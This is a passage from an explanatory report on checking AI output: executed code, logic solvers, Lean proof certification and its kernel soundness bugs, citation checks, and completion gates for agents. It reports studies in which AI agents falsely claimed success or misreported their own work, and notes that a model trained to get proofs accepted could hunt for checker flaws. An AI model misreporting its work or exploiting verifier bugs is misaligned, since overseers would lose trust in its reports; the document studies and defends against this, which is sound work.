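| Support check | A claim and a passage | The passage backs the claim | Whether the passage is true, current and relevant |
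| State check | A condition and a system's records | The condition held when checked | Whether the condition covers everything the user wanted |

### Running the calculation

Running code eliminates mistakes such as a wrong carry. A program that multiplies 487 by 236 returns 114,932 every time. The model still has to run the program and copy the result correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes failed to do this in Bie and colleagues' addition tests.

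Code does not correct a problem the model has set up wrongly. In the tablet problem, a model that miscounts the gaps would write a program to multiply 10 by 8. The computer would correctly return 80, with no error message, and the model would still give the wrong answer, Thursday at 4 p.m.

A second program that steps through the doses instead of using the model's formula can expose the mistake. It could start at 8 a.m. on Monday, record a dose, move forward eight hours and repeat until it has recorded ten doses. The last one falls on Thursday at 8 a.m. Testing the formula on a single tablet also exposes the mistake, because the formula gives eight hours between the first dose and the last when the answer should be zero.

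Such tests take almost no effort to run, but someone has to think of them. A model that writes both the program and the tests may make the same counting mistake in both, for example by counting 16 hours for two tablets.

### Translating a rule for a logic solver

A logic solver is a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from premises written in symbols. It searches for a case in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false. If it proves there is no such case, the conclusion follows. A language model can translate a question into symbols and leave the deduction to a solver. This avoids the model's mistakes in deduction, but the answer can still be wrong if the model mistranslates the question.

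Take section 12 of Arden's Housing Code, from the invented Reed memo. It gives a landlord 30 days to return a deposit, counted from the day the tenant moves out or the day the tenant provides a forwarding address, whichever is later. Let m, a and r be the days of the year on which the tenant moved out, the tenant gave the address and the landlord returned the deposit. For Reed, m = 60 (1 March), a = 79 (20 March) and r = 100 (10 April). A deposit is late only if the landlord has missed both possible deadlines:

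late ↔ (r > m + 30) ∧ (r > a + 30)

Here ↔ means "if and only if" and ∧ means "and". Since 100 is more than 90 but less than 109, the solver proves that Reed's landlord paid on time.

The statute uses the word "or", however, and a model could easily carry it over into the formula, where the symbol is ∨:

late ↔ (r > m + 30) ∨ (r > a + 30)

Now a single missed deadline counts as paying late, so the solver proves that the landlord paid late. The proof is valid. A second solver would confirm it, because the mistake came before the solver received its input.

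One way to check a translation is to test it on extreme cases. Suppose a tenant gives the address 60 days after moving out and the landlord pays the next day. The second formula makes this landlord late before they could have known where to send the money, which suggests that the formula is wrong. Another way is to have two people or models translate the rule separately, then use the solver to search for dates for which the translations give different results. The solver would return a case like Reed's, and a person could decide which result the statute requires. If both translations contain the same wrong "or", the solver will find no difference.

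### What Lean certifies

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have used one called Lean for recent AI proofs. In Lean, the statement of a theorem and its proof are separate pieces of code. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lecture 14*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel tests each inference by the same rules, no matter who or what wrote the proof or how confident they were.

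The kernel can't test whether the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and a careless formal version might read

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

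This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof.

A formal theorem can also be correct but narrower than the result it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and some of the formalisations were probably unfinished,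 so the 13% covers all mismatches between papers and code, not just mistranslations. But a reader who knew only that one of these 38 "came with Lean code" could wrongly conclude that the main theorem had been formally checked.

Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of error a complete formal proof would have exposed.

Reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. Experts have carefully checked Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but it lacks many advanced definitions, so the people or models who formalise a result have to write the missing ones. The Xena blog describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A system from the company Axiom has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that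 lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal theorem means, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully.

In that case, the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system could prove it. If a definition on the list were wrong, a real group would probably be missing, so the theorem's claim that the list is complete would be false and no proof would exist. This reasoning does not apply to every theorem, because many wrong definitions make a statement easier to prove.

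Rechecking a long proof also takes computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. When the blog's author tried to check it on an ordinary machine, the machine ran out of memory. The check succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced in November 2026, has about 17 million lines, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

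Even so, a machine check saves a great deal of work, because people have to read only the statement and its definitions rather than check everything. First Proof is a project that tests AI on research mathematics. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that one of the main findings from the project's second batch of problems was how hard the solutions were to check.

### What people still had to judge in the Yang–Mills proof

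Two of OpenAI's results from autumn 2026 show how much can depend on the exact statement being proved. The first, in September, was a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time, if an outside force acts on the fluid. The Lean proof has about 230,000 lines. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* explains that this is not the Millennium Prize problem, which has no such force and is expected to be much harder. Some critics also disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published material made a narrower claim than OpenAI's original announcement.

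The second result, from October, is a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and "exists" means that it has a consistent mathematical definition. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five outside experts, who published their findings in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question for them was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

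In a statement on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were checking whether the definitions and the problem statement matched standard usage in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. By 25 November, they had found that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

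A theorem of this kind states that an object with certain listed properties exists. If the list is too short, a different object may also have those properties, much as either three or four people could satisfy the conditions in the seating puzzle. Lean can verify that the constructed object has every property on the list, but only someone who knows the physics can judge whether the list is long enough. In this case, the construction was right, but the first test was inadequate because it might also have accepted a construction of something else.

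The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, another fault that proof checkers don't detect. Douglas and colleagues also released the rest of OpenAI's material, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems they already knew about. Readers can therefore tell which of the machine-checked results people have also checked.

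### When the proof checker is wrong

Lean's kernel is a program and can have bugs. The most serious kind is a soundness bug, which lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Since anything follows from a contradiction, one such proof can be used to "prove" every statement.

Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in July 2026. Both allowed code that runs while Lean processes a file to make the kernel accept a bad proof. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only malicious code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and according to Lean's release history (Lean, 2026), such code already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted.

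The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof had no openly missing steps, and Lean accepted it even though it was invalid. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and the developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

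Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for checking proofs from an untrusted author. One file, the challenge, contains the theorem, and another, the solution, contains the proof. The user names the theorems to check and lists the axioms that the proof may use. This prevents the author from quietly changing the theorem or assuming the result as a new axiom. Comparator can also recheck the proof with nanoda, a separately written kernel.

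Comparator protected against the first bug but not the second. Nanoda did not have the second bug, but according to Lean, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and a different one in nanoda. Two kernels therefore protect much better than one against accidental errors, because an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger a flaw in both. They offer less protection when an author, or a model trained to get proofs accepted, searches for flaws in both. Lean FRO, which develops Lean, plans a simple command that will let every user recheck a proof with another kernel.

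These bugs are a much smaller risk than a misstated theorem, because exploiting one takes unusual code that has no use in an ordinary proof, while a wrong definition can look normal.

### Checking claims against sources

Most factual and legal claims have no formal proof, so a checker has to compare them with documents. A typical system works in three steps:

1. **Split the answer into claims.** A language model rewrites each sentence as short statements that a reader can judge separately.
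2. **Retrieve evidence.** The system looks up the cited source or searches a collection for relevant passages.
3. **Check support.** A person or a model decides whether the passages support each claim, contradict it or do neither.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims matters because the sentence can be partly right. Suppose a pharmacy leaflet reads: "Take one tablet every eight hours. If the tablets upset your stomach, take them with food. Do not take them for more than five days." A model cites the leaflet and writes that the patient should take a tablet every eight hours with food for five days.

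| Claim | What the leaflet supports |
|---|---|
| Take one tablet every eight hours | The claim as written |
| Take the tablets with food | Only if they upset the stomach |
| Take the tablets for five days | Five days as a maximum, not as the length of the course |

The leaflet exists and covers all three topics, so a quick check of the whole sentence might miss the two errors that checking each claim reveals.

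Splitting an answer into claims can also cause mistakes. If the model had correctly written "take them with food if they upset your stomach", a careless split could drop the condition and make a good answer look wrong. A claim checker also checks only what the answer contains, so an answer that omitted the five-day limit would pass, even though a patient might need that information most.

Checking that a source exists is far easier to automate than checking that it supports the claim. Suppose a set of legal briefs contains 100 citations, of which 5 are invented and 10 refer to real cases that do not support the point. A perfect lookup would remove the 5 invented citations, but 10 of the remaining 95, or about 11%, would still be wrong.

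A support check would catch many of those errors, but it can miss changes in the law. *Hale v. Orr*, the outdated decision in version B of the Reed memo, would pass both checks.

Each kind of check also makes its own errors. A lookup can flag a real case as invented if its database is incomplete. It can also miss an invented case. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports this failure in a program meant to catch invented legal citations. The program recognised citations by patterns it built from its own list of genuine ones. An invented case in an unfamiliar series of law reports matched no pattern, so the program never examined it and passed the document.

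Checking whether a source supports a claim usually takes a language model or a person. A model can wrongly accept a claim, as described in the previous section, although judging one claim against one passage is easier than judging a whole argument. A person is slower and costs more, so many systems stop after looking up the source.

### An agent's report and the state of the world

The best evidence of whether an agent has finished a task is often in the system it was working on, as with the airline refund that never reached the database. Researchers can therefore measure whether the agent did the task separately from whether its report was right.

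Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, did this with 20 models that controlled an agent in simulated houses. The agent saw only a camera view and received no signal that an action had worked. In each of 1,000 episodes, it had to do something such as turn on a lamp, then end with a report. A program compared the report with the hidden state of the house and gave two scores:

- W is the share of episodes in which the task condition held at the end.
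- B is the share in which the condition held and the agent also reported it correctly.

| Model | W | B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4.5 |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B completed almost the same share of tasks, but their B scores differ by 19.7 points. InternVL often finished a task without reporting success and continued until it ran out of steps.

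The difference between W and B covers only episodes in which the condition held, so it doesn't count false reports of success on unfinished tasks. GPT-5.4 has a small difference, yet false reports made up a large part of its failures. The stopping signal can therefore be wrong in both directions, and an evaluation has to count the two kinds of error separately.

Chen and colleagues also tried telling the agents whether their actions had worked. This helped most models complete more tasks, but it improved the final reports only for models whose reports already tended to reflect the state of the house.

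Newer models still make false claims. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs to control a simulated two-armed robot, with three attempts at each of 25 tasks. A hidden program judged the physical result. The table includes Claude Opus 5 with two different harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent). The last column is calculated from the published counts and excludes attempts that ended without a claim.

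| Agent | Attempts that succeeded | Success claims that were right | Failures claimed as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 55 of 75 | 54 of 57 | 3 of 17 |
| Claude Opus 5, test's own harness | 37 of 75 | 36 of 49 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 34 of 75 | 30 of 41 | 11 of 23 |

When GPT-6 Astra claimed success, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 73% for both versions of Claude Opus 5. Astra had fewer failures to misreport, which explains part of the difference, but it was also better at recognising failure. When Claude failed and gave a verdict, it claimed success almost half the time. The samples are small and come from one set of simulated tasks, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

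In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a test had passed. Problems became less frequent overall between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. These figures leave out false reports that developers didn't notice or complain about, so they don't show the total rate.

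### Taking the decision away from the agent

If an agent's report is unreliable, a separate program called a completion gate can determine when the task is complete. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested one on a live data service that stores files at several sites. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, had to copy a file to a named site or delete it everywhere. Copies take time to arrive, so the service can accept a request long before the file is in place.

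Before each task, an operator set a condition to be met and a 30-second deadline. For a copying task, the number of bytes at the target site had to equal the size of the original. A program that the agent could not influence checked the condition every three seconds.

The researchers first ran the agents without a gate and compared five ways of deciding whether a task was complete. The method in the last row has no errors by definition, because the others were judged against it.

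| Basis for accepting the task | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Completed copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No errors or alarms from the service | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A model judge reading the agent's log | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One reading of the service's state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Repeated readings until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

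In 20 of the 21 false reports about copies, the agent had checked the service before it claimed success. Six times it found nothing at the target. Five times it took the successful start of a transfer as proof that the file had arrived, and four times it mistook the total size of a folder for the size of the file. In another five cases the copy did arrive, but after the deadline, though the paper elsewhere gives four late arrivals. So about 16 of the 21 reports described something that had not happened, and the rest were wrong only about the time.

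The model judge accepted no failures, but it was too strict to be useful. It failed to accept 20 of the 33 completed copies and all 40 completed deletions, often because its verdict was "not determined" or unreadable.

With the gate in place, a task counted as complete only when the program had observed the condition. If a copy failed, the system either restarted the agent with the correct target or waited and checked again. In half of the 112 trials, the researchers also delayed the transfer so that the first attempt would miss its deadline. The gate accepted 109 copies, and later readings contradicted none of them. The other three trials ended with the system reporting that it could not verify the result.

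The gate added between 5% and 17% to the cost of running the two models for which the researchers had billing data. The checking program itself used only about a third of one processor core when monitoring 100 tasks at once.

The later readings tested the same condition as the gate, so they don't show that the copies were good in other ways. A file of the right length with corrupted contents would have passed. Orzechowski and colleagues note that the guarantee covers only this condition, and a stricter one, such as a comparison of checksums, would require more from the service.

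Adding a few lines that told the agents the exact target, condition and deadline reduced failures from 23 to 8 out of 56. But the agents reported six of those eight failures as complete, so the gate was still needed.

Writing the condition is another translation step. In this study, a prompt turned all 112 written goals into the correct conditions, but the goals followed two fixed templates. Free-form requests are harder, partly because they may require several things at once. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that involve several devices, such as reading a code on a phone and entering it in a form on a computer. The best agent completed 12.5% of the tasks. In 28.7% of failed runs, the agent had met at least one of the conditions, so a gate that tested only that condition would have accepted those runs.

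### Testing the gate

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a general design for such systems, called a "bounded loop". It has a worker that attempts the task, a gate that the worker cannot edit and a fixed budget. The worker's claim to have finished has no effect. A task counts as done only if a verdict from the gate appears in a record designed to reveal tampering. An outsider can check that record afterwards.

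Several loops can form a chain in which a failure at a late step sends the work back to an earlier one. Each return restores the spent attempts, so two steps could in principle keep sending work back to each other for ever. The researchers prove that the process must end if all the steps share a single limit R on the number of returns. The largest possible number of attempts is then

(R + 1) · (sum of the attempts allowed at each step)

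With three steps and four attempts at each, one pass takes at most 12 attempts. Two returns allow three passes, so the operator knows before the work begins that the limit is 36 attempts.

The proof guarantees that there is a verdict, but not that it is right. To test the gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged finished work in known ways and counted how often the gates still accepted it. They found 47 faulty gates in software that they had already released and reviewed. Many had a simple flaw that the researchers call vacuity, which means that the gate passed if the thing it was supposed to check was missing. For example, a gate that looks for errors in a report finds none if the worker has deleted the report.

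After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work, but the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to guide the repairs. When they tested the repaired gates, without further changes, on new kinds of damage, the false-accept rate was 23.3%. A gate's score on familiar errors can therefore be a poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar ones.

Another flaw, self-attestation, is harder to find by damaging the work, because the fault lies in the checking software. The work is present and the standard is strict, but the gate tests a value supplied by the party being checked. In one case, the record of which gate had run relied on the gate's own report. The remedy is to take the value from a source the worker can't control, as the data-service study did by reading the number of bytes directly.

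Some requirements, such as clear writing, are hard to turn into a fixed rule, so a system may need a language model to judge them. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that adding the model cannot increase false accepts if work must pass both the fixed-rule gate and the model. The model can reject work that the gate accepts but cannot overturn the gate's rejections. However, the system may reject more good work.

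The separation between worker and gate limits who can edit what, but the researchers do not claim that the two make independent errors. A language model that writes both may misunderstand the task in the same way twice. An agent that schedules the ten tablets could have no access to its gate and still pass with the wrong answer, "Thursday at 4 p.m.", because the gate's author also made the mistake of multiplying ten by eight.
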